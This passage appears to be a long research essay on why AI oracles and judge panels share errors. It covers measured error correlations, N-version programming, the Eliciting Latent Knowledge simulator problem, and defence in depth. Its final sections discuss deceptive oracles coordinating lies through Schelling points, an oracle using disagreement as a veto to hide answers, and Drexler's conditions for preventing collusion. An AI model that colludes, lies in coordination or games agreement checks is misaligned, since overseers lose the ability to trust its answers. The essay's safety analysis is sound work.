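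Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven companies each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each pair was the most common response among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

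The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than its best member. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 of the original 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

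Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the most common human response to an ambiguous pair of sentences isn't necessarily right. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Ten human annotators were worth four to six votes by a rougher estimate, so people disagreed with the majority more independently than the models did.

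Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models with Jev, a system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The four systems made 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated these errors too.

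The human ratings may explain part of this result. On six of the seven datasets with rating scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could happen if the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down. Part of the similarity between the systems would then come from their not having been told those conventions, so the result would be weaker evidence of how they would do on a question of fact.

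### Whether it helps to use different model families

People who want a second oracle could choose one from a different developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps. They used five collections of true and false claims and 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

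Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. Yet both probes accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With a second type of probe, both accepted slightly more false claims in cross-family pairs (8.9%) than in same-family pairs (8.4%).

One reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement. The rest was overlap expected by chance from models that make so many errors, and choosing a different family does not reduce it. Another reason is that two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, cross-family pairs had about one percentage point less false agreement with one type of probe and no less with the other. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

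For these models, the accuracy of the pair mattered more than whether its members came from different families. This may not be true of more accurate oracles. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by about a sixth when the error rate is 20%, but by more than a quarter when it is 1%.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims, the rate of false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, so looking inside the models did not provide a more independent check.

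### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Researchers can calculate an error correlation only if they know which answers were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues devised a contradiction test that reveals some shared errors without this information:

1. Pair each claim with another so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is less than 72, and the other that it is greater.
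2. Ask two models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

When both models accept two claims that can't both be true, we know without doing any arithmetic that they have agreed on at least one false claim. The rate of false agreement is therefore at least the share of pairs where this happens.

The test misses cases where the models are wrong but consistent. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The test establishes a minimum of six shared errors. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as both models being right. The researchers proved that no analysis of the answers alone can raise the minimum without further assumptions, because the answers would be the same if the true and false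 claims were swapped.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false. Without an answer key, the test could certify between 2% and 11% as false.

Doctors could use the test by asking two oracles whether the protein is safe and, separately, whether it is unsafe. If both oracles said yes to both questions, the doctors would have proof of a shared error. But a capable oracle would rarely contradict itself like this, so the doctors would learn least from the test when checking the capable oracles they would prefer to use.

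Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find shared errors among the claims that two models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement from a familiar dataset, it ranked the shared error as more suspicious 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 90% on familiar data, so reading each model more accurately was more useful for finding shared errors than a special analysis of the two together.

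### Panels that have worked

The most encouraging results come from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems without seeing each other's work, and took the most common final answer. The table shows how often all four gave the same wrong answer, and how often they were right when they all agreed.

| Problems | Same wrong answer from all four, as a share of all problems | Correct when all four agreed |
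|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, so people could have accepted most of the answers with very few mistakes. The panel also helped choose among solutions in another experiment, where one model wrote 12 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Choosing that model's most common answer solved 36.7% of the problems, while choosing with the panel's help solved 56.7%. No way of choosing could have done better, because the remaining problems had no correct solution among the 12.

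The AIME result comes from only 60 problems, so the true rate of unanimous errors could still be almost 5%. The rate can be higher in mathematics too, and was 4.0% on a collection of olympiad problems. The 3.0% for GPQA understates how often unanimous answers were wrong. It is a share of all 198 questions, but the models agreed on only about 26 of them, and six of those answers were wrong.

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel of judges did better by majority vote than any of its members. The Amazon researchers combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. The judges read 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether each one supported a stated fact, such as the product's colour, contradicted it or left it open. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the majority vote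 matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

This comparison favours the panel because the panel's own votes helped decide most of the answers it was scored against. An AI had generated each description to fit a particular label, and the researchers accepted that label as correct without further review if a majority of the panel agreed with it. This happened for 89% of the descriptions.

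A separate audit gives better evidence. Two experts, the second unable to see the first one's decisions, checked 100 of the accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, and neither overturned any. Zero errors in 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. Each audited label also had support from outside the panel, because it matched the label that the description was written to fit. That label came from how the text was made rather than from reading it, which is the kind of separate route to a conclusion that Goldman had in mind.

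In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested a panel of three models on 1,189 questions about real events. The models read the same web sources and answered yes or no. In a prediction market, an "oracle" is whatever decides how a bet turned out, so the models judged events that had already happened instead of forecasting them.

The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.9%, and giving confident models more weight raised it to 83.4%. Three independent models of similar accuracy would have reached about 91%, but these models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69.

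Agreement was much more useful for deciding which answers to accept. The three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88% of them. When they disagreed, the majority answer was right 58% of the time. On 563 questions, the models agreed and reported high confidence, and 97.9% of those answers were right. A market could automatically settle these questions, which are almost half of the total, and leave the rest to people.

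The unanimous mistakes show some limits of this approach. On one question, none of the sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models concluded that he hadn't. On another, the sources suggested that a bill's Medicaid cuts would exceed a threshold, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A fourth model with better sources might have corrected the first mistake, but the second came from how the models interpreted the evidence they had.

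Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, and accuracy fell to 76%. The paper attributes this to persuasive wrong arguments, but its figures don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even when all three agreed before seeing any arguments, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without discussion. Something else about the set-up probably caused most of the drop.

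### Why some panels help more than others

Lower error correlation doesn't explain why the mathematics panel did so well. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, higher than in Kohli's panel. By the formula, the four models were worth only 1.7 effective votes.

The formula accounts for whether models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If four models all fail on one, and each independently has a 20% chance of making the most tempting mistake, all four will make it only 0.16% of the time. Usually their answers will differ, and people will know that something is wrong. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that fail on it always agree.

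However, the limited number of possible answers does not by itself explain why models make the same errors. Liu suggests that the format of MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, forces wrong answers to coincide. But four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times, which is far too rare to explain unanimous errors on 14.3% of all questions. Most of these errors must have had a common cause, such as the same misconception or a mistake in the answer key. When Liu examined the unanimous errors on GPQA, the models had often applied the same convention, for example by giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

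Doctors could take advantage of this by asking two oracles for the highest safe dose, how quickly the liver clears the protein, and which tissues it reaches, rather than only whether it is safe. Oracles that were wrong for unrelated reasons would be unlikely to give the same answers. If the answers did match, the doctors could largely rule out coincidence, but the oracles might still have used the same faulty model of the liver.

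A panel of oracles can do worse than its best member because the weaker ones can outvote it. In Kohli's main experiment, removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six cases out of nine. Liu found that voting does not beat the strongest model when the members are very unequal in skill. This favors using the best oracle alone, but only if people can tell which one is best, and for that they need questions with known answers.

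Disagreements within a panel can be useful even when its members' errors are highly correlated. When Kohli's nine judges were not unanimous, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when they all agreed. If the oracles disagree about the protein, at least one of them is wrong, and the doctors have good reason to wait. Agreement among the oracles is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

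### Questions with no known answers

All these tests used questions whose answers people already knew or could look up. The hardest questions for a superhuman oracle would have no answer key, so nobody could measure the error correlation on them directly. People would have to measure it on questions they can check and assume it is similar on the rest.

It is hard to predict which way that assumption would be wrong. Studies by Goel et al. and Kim et al. found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so the correlation might be higher for stronger systems than for any they tested. But if people grade a superhuman oracle against human answers, it will lose marks wherever it is right and the answer key is wrong. Two excellent oracles would lose marks on the same questions, so their errors would look highly correlated even though both had answered correctly.

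Labeling mistakes don't seem to explain the error correlations in current models, at least for probes. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, one type of probe had an error correlation of 0.36 on the dataset with the most reliable labels and 0.19 on the one with the least reliable.

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts. Most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens on the predicted day. People could test oracles the same way, by recording their predictions and waiting to see whether they come true. To learn what agreement is worth, they would have to record how often the oracles were wrong together as well as how often each was wrong.

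It takes a lot of evidence to show that very reliable oracles make independent mistakes. Suppose that each of two oracles accepts one in every 1,000 false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false claim in a million. If their error correlation is 0.36, both will accept about one in 2,800. Even with that correlation, a test of both oracles on 1,000 false claims would have about a 70% chance of showing no shared mistakes. The testers could easily conclude that the oracles fail independently when each repeats more than a third of the other's mistakes.

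## Why oracles built to the same specification fail together

People need to know why two oracles fail together before they can choose a second oracle that would fail differently, and an error correlation doesn't explain the cause. Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed, because they hoped to build very reliable systems from several less reliable programs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

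In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red whenever two programs disagreed. The argument for the method assumed that such programs fail independently.

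Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that takes simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

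Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification.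 The students hadn't learned the mistakes from a single teacher either, since all the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom exercise and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams worked from a much longer specification. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

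Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that testing independence means comparing which inputs programs fail on, not counting identical faults. Some of their own programs had failed on the same input because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not published such a comparison, and their 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. This settled the narrow question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour. The critics may still have been right that a better process would leave fewer shared faults, but they had no data to support this.

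Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

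Using different programming languages barely helped. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures in total, so at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had concluded that the same specification was not to blame.

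Voting still helped in both experiments. On average, a single AI-written program failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that trios of the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably worse than some single programs.

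### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even when their authors have had no contact at all. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to a given specification. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. If people pick two programs at random and run them on that input, the programs fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

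E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is what we would expect if the oracles failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.01% of the time. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs and 50 times as often. This happens even though nobody copied anyone else's program, because once one program has failed, the input must be hard, and the chance that the other fails too rises from 1% to 50%.

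A majority vote among three programs doesn't help here, because two or more of them fail on a hard input half the time, as often as a single program does. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, a majority of three would fail on about 65% of them, and adding more programs would push that figure towards 100%. If only 10% failed, a majority of three would fail on 2.8%. A panel therefore reduces errors on questions that most of its members can answer, but adds errors on questions that most of them get wrong.

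Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Engineers would need 17 programs to get the failure rate of the majority below one in a billion, but they would think five were enough if they wrongly assumed that the programs failed independently.

For oracles, the population is all the systems that developers might train with similar data and methods. A protein unlike any that people have studied is likely to be hard for all of them. The doctors can't use the model to find out how hard, because to estimate *θ* for one protein they would need many separately trained oracles and the right answer. The model also describes averages, so a particular pair of oracles may do better or worse.

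Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods. If *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub> describe which inputs are hard for each method, the probability that one program of each kind will both fail is

E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

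The covariance can be negative. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard for each method, and half of its programs fail on each of those inputs while none fail on the rest. If the two methods have entirely different hard inputs, a mixed pair never fails together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both, the pair fails together 0.25% of the time. So the doctors gain most from a second oracle that has trouble with different questions. Littlewood and colleagues point out, though, that a pair from one excellent method can beat a mixed pair if the other method produces much less reliable programs.

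### When training rewards the wrong answer

In these experiments, a correct program had the best possible score. Training can also give several oracles the same wrong target, and then the oracles that score best will share an error.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a basic version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally while the people watching see nothing wrong.

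Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies. The human simulator works out what a person looking at the evidence would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever that person would be right.

Training compares the reporter's answers only with those a human checker would give. If the checkers are right about all 10,000 training questions, both the translator and the simulator get a perfect score. If the checkers are wrong about 100, the simulator still gets a perfect score, but the translator loses 100 points for answering those questions correctly. Removing those mistakes from the data would only bring the translator level with the simulator.

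For the cancer doctors, the training questions would be about drugs whose effects people already know. Suppose the oracle's internal model implies that the new protein causes infertility, in a way no doctor would suspect. The translator reports the infertility, but the simulator's answer is that the protein is safe.

Suppose that five developers separately train oracles on the same labels. If the labels contain mistakes, all five training runs favour the simulator. If the labels are perfect, something else has to decide between the two reporters, such as which is easier to learn. If a coin toss decided each run, all five oracles would become simulators only about 3% of the time, and the doctors would usually see them disagree about the protein. But if a neural network can learn to model a person's beliefs more easily than it can learn to translate an alien model of biology, that will probably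 be true in every run. The five oracles would then agree without any attempt to coordinate, and the doctors would learn from their agreement only what a human checker would have thought.

The report considers many ways to favour the translator and looks for a plausible case in which each one fails. For example, developers could penalize complicated reporters because translating may be simpler than simulating a person, but translating might be harder if the predictor is complicated enough. Developers could also give the checkers AI assistants to reduce their mistakes. A simulator of these better-informed checkers would be wrong about fewer things, but it would still fit the labels perfectly. These are worst cases, and the report does not claim that real systems will learn to simulate people.

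Different checkers would give a panel some protection. If oncologists labelled one oracle's training data and fertility specialists labelled another's, two simulators would have different blind spots and might disagree about the protein. The panel could then expose a problem that at least one group would have noticed, but not one that both would have missed.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without human labels. They searched its internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth by giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Answers based on this signal were, on average, about four percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly. But in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and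 colleagues proved that many other features pass the same test. When they added a character's opinion to each text, the method could pick up that opinion instead of the truth. A human checker's beliefs could also pass, since someone who thinks the protein is safe will deny that it is unsafe.

Alex Mallen and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity in prompts without Bob, where the models answered correctly. When Bob appeared, the classifiers could still recover much of the models' latent knowledge, even on harder questions than those in the training set. This shows that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that people can sometimes read the right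 answer from its internal activity. It is less clear whether the method would work on an oracle that had learned to simulate people throughout its training, rather than in response to one name.

### Errors that a comparison cannot reveal

Systems can also agree simply because they work from the same faulty material. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a program that analysed a satellite catalogue and calculated its results in two ways as a check. Both calculations used the same table of status codes, which had some of the meanings wrong, so no input could have made them disagree about a code. The errors were found only when, after a second look at the data, somebody read the catalogue's own documentation.

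Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, states the general principle as a lemma. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question about a quantity. System *a*'s answer is then

*Z*<sub>a</sub> = *Y* + *c* + *e*<sub>a</sub>,

where *c* is the part of the error that all the systems share and *e*<sub>a</sub> is the part specific to system *a*. The difference between two systems' answers is

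*Z*<sub>a</sub> − *Z*<sub>b</sub> = *e*<sub>a</sub> − *e*<sub>b</sub>.

The truth and any shared error cancel when we subtract one oracle's answer from another's. Suppose the highest safe dose of the protein is 10 milligrams, a misleading trial makes every oracle's estimate 5 milligrams too high, and two oracles also make separate errors of +1 and −1 milligrams. They answer 16 and 14. The gap is 2 milligrams, and it would still be 2 if the trial had misled them by 0 or by 500. The same is true of yes-or-no answers, where an error that flips both doesn't change whether they match.

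The lemma is simple algebra and holds for any group of systems. It means that checking whether systems agree can't reveal an error they share, however many questions people ask, unless people also use information from elsewhere, as Gorbett and colleagues do in their contradiction test.

Gun measured how large the shared part can be in practice. He had built a system to search American companies' annual reports for debt covenants, which are conditions in loan agreements, such as a limit on how much a company may borrow relative to its earnings. Four language models read the same selected passages from 15,600 reports, with the same prompt and rules for accepting an answer. Each model flagged about one report in five as stating a numerical threshold.

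He then changed one of the shared rules so that the system also counted thresholds in loan documents attached to the reports. Every model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but no pair's rate of disagreement changed by more than 0.3 points. In 310 reports, all four models switched from no to yes together. The choice of rule would matter to a researcher, because disclosure of covenants seemed to have risen by about 13 points since the early 2000s without the attachments, and by less than 8 with them.

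To find the remaining errors, Gun had two stronger models read 420 of the reports in full and settled their disagreements himself. When all four original models had answered yes, they were right in 138 of 140 cases. When all four had answered no, the readers found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports. After weighting the sample and adding some known cases, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous noes were wrong. A standard statistical method that infers accuracy from the models' answers alone had put the chance of such an error at less than 0.01%.

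All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared:

- In five, the threshold was outside the passages that the system had selected for the models to read.
- In eight, it was in a kind of clause that the prompt did not ask the models to record as a threshold.
- In two, the threshold was a formula, and the system counted only numbers.
- In one, all four models found the threshold, but it ran across a page break and the system rejected their quotations.

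Half of these were mistakes in the specification, because the prompt asked for less than Gun wanted. Specifying a covenant this way is like defining a cure as five-year survival and forgetting to ask about fertility.

The 5% depends on Gun's broad definition of a threshold. For the most ordinary kind of covenant, the estimate falls to about 1%. The readers were also language models, so they could have missed some of the same things. Some shared rules do cause visible disagreement. When Gun removed a filter that relied on each model's own judgment about what kind of contract it was reading, disagreement fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points. He recommends reading a random sample of the cases where every system agrees, since people who review only disagreements never see them.

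### What each kind of difference can remove

People who want a second oracle to make different mistakes can vary several things about it.

| What differs | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Whatever the data, design and target lead every run to learn |
| Training data | Mistakes from a source that only one oracle used | Gaps and biases in all the available research |
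| Architecture | Mistakes due to what one design finds hard to learn | Mistakes in the data or the target |
| Developer | One company's choices about data, training and testing | Mistakes from public data and standard methods |
| Objective | Harms that one definition of success leaves out | Harms that every definition leaves out |
| Checking method | Mistakes that affect only one way of finding out | Mistakes in assumptions that both methods use |

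The first of these takes the least work and is probably the weakest. Gun ran one of his models a second time without retraining it, which is an even smaller change than a new seed. On a random sample of reports, its answers differed from its own earlier ones 2.8% of the time and from the other models' 5.3% of the time, so a good part of the apparent diversity between models may have been noise. The rerun also reproduced 308 of the 310 changes that all the models had made.

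Using oracles from different developers can reduce shared errors only to a limited extent, as the measurements of language models showed. Gun also asked 12 models from nine developers a yes-or-no question about passages from 500 documents. A typical pair erred together 5.6 times as often as independent models would have, judged against reference answers that he partly corrected. But all 12 read the same selected passages, so some of the overlap may come from documents that were hard for all the models.

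A second objective can catch an omission in the first, but only if whoever writes it thinks about the problem afresh. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so they differed only in wording. If the committee that defined a cure as five-year survival also writes the second definition, it may forget fertility again. The doctors would do better to have people with different expertise write the second definition, or to ask the second oracle to list every organ whose function the protein changes.

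A different checking method usually helps most, because it can work without relying on the oracles' training. Aircraft designers use instruments based on different physical principles to measure the same speed. The doctors could give the protein to animals and see whether they still breed, which would reveal the infertility even if every oracle had learned from the same misleading trials. But the result may not carry over to humans. Littlewood and colleagues add that aircraft instruments can still fail together if the software that processes their readings has similar design faults.

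### Whether safety techniques share failures

The same question arises for the techniques developers use to make an oracle safe. Many developers now rely on defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back each other up. This adds little safety if the protections all fail under the same conditions.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* assesses whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to seven such conditions. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, an AI that becomes deceptive early in training, collusion between AIs, and tasks for which checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training share five vulnerabilities. All three add a final stage of training to a model that already has most of its abilities, and need somebody or something to judge its outputs.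 A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than three techniques with unrelated weaknesses would provide.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a network. Debate is vulnerable to five of the conditions but should still work under early deception. Representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception but works under four of the five conditions that threaten debate. Both fail if a model behaves well in training and then generalizes dangerously. According to the paper, that condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

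Scientist AI and iterated amplification do best overall, except on cost. This may be partly because nobody has built a leading model with either, so their other weaknesses have had little chance to appear. The paper describes its judgments as exploratory and uncertain.

A list of shared vulnerabilities also doesn't tell developers how likely the techniques are to fail together. To calculate that, they would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it, which are the quantities in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI becomes deceptive early, and that each of three techniques then fails half the time and otherwise always works. Each technique fails 5% of the time, so if their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 8,000 cases, but they actually do so once in 80. Even that figure assumes that the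 techniques fail independently once the AI is deceptive, and a deceptive AI might look for a way to defeat all three at once.

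## Oracles that may lie, and whether they would coordinate

An oracle that lies on purpose can choose its false answers with the other oracles in mind. If the doctors ask five oracles whether the protein is safe, a single liar will probably stand out, but if all five lie and answer "yes", their answers look the same as those of five honest oracles describing a safe protein. Oracles collude when each supports a false answer because it expects the others to do so, whether or not they communicate.

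### Truth as a meeting point

In their 2012 paper on controlling an oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested isolating oracles from one another to make collusion difficult. People would build several oracles with different code, ask them all the same question, and prevent them from communicating. An oracle that wants to deceive people then has a coordination problem, because its answer will differ from the others unless they all tell the same lie.

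The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve such problems. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand. Many choose Grand Central Terminal at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Economists call an answer like this a Schelling point.

For isolated oracles, the truth is a natural Schelling point. Suppose three oracles each want to overstate the highest safe dose of the protein. If they choose independently from 20 equally attractive false figures, all three will name the same one only once in 400 times. But all three can work out the true figure, so an oracle that mainly wants to avoid exposure does best to give that figure.

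Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a version of the proposal in which the oracles have slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism compares their answers and shows them to people only if all the answers agree. Bostrom assumes that each oracle would infer the others' existence from what it knows about human society, but he thinks people might be able to hide some details of how each one works. He expects the method to reduce the risk of manipulation only slightly, and says that consensus might be a sign of a true answer.

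Bostrom adds that the method suits oracles better than AIs that act. Two honest AIs could carry out the same command through different but equally good sequences of actions, and comparing them would wrongly suggest a conflict. A well-framed question has only a few suitable answers, such as "yes" and "no". He is right about honest oracles, but having few possible answers also makes it easier for dishonest oracles to coordinate. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so liars don't have to work out which lie to tell. Asking for a figure, such as the dose, makes lies harder to coordinate and also helps to expose unrelated mistakes.

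Even then, some lies are Schelling points too, such as the answer the listener hopes to hear. Finding the true dose takes a lot of biology, but an oracle can often tell from the question that the doctors would like the protein to be safe. The doctors could try to hide this by asking about the protein along with 50 others, some of them known poisons, without indicating which one they favour. A superintelligent oracle might still guess, for example because only one of the molecules looks like a cancer drug.

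### What to do when the oracles disagree

If the doctors respond to a disagreement between the oracles by discarding the question and asking another, liars can keep trying without penalty. For example, a group of oracles might attempt a harmful lie on every question and manage to coordinate 5% of the time. The chance that at least one lie gets through in 100 questions is then over 99% if the doctors discard each failed attempt and carry on, but 5% if they halt the project at the first disagreement.

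Discarding questions also gives every oracle a veto. For example, an oracle that doesn't want people to learn how to detect deception could disagree with the others whenever the subject came up, and the comparison would hide the others' true answers. In Bostrom's version, people don't see conflicting answers. This protects them from manipulative messages, but somebody should at least find out that a conflict occurred and what the question was.

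Another reason to stop is that when two oracles disagree about something both should be able to answer, at least one is lying or less competent than its builders believed. Either problem casts doubt on that oracle's earlier answers, including the ones the others agreed with.

But honest oracles will also disagree. Kota's three models disagreed on more than one in six prediction-market questions, so a strict rule would have halted that project almost immediately. The rule works best for questions on which competent, honest oracles would nearly always agree. For harder questions, people need a way to tell, while the project is paused, whether the disagreement came from an honest mistake.

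### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can do much more than isolate a few oracles and hope they settle on the truth. He argued this in a 2019 report, which he adapted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He recalls describing the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990 and says Minsky urged him to publish it.

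Drexler argues that whether AIs collude depends on conditions their developers control. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | How developers could arrange the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part | Use several systems to propose competing answers |
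| Sensitivity to defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Diversity | Systems share histories and objectives | Systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics conflicting jobs |
| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels | Connect components only where the task requires it |
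| Repetition | Systems make repeated decisions and observe each other's | Each decision is a single move that others can barely observe | Use fixed models that treat each question as new |
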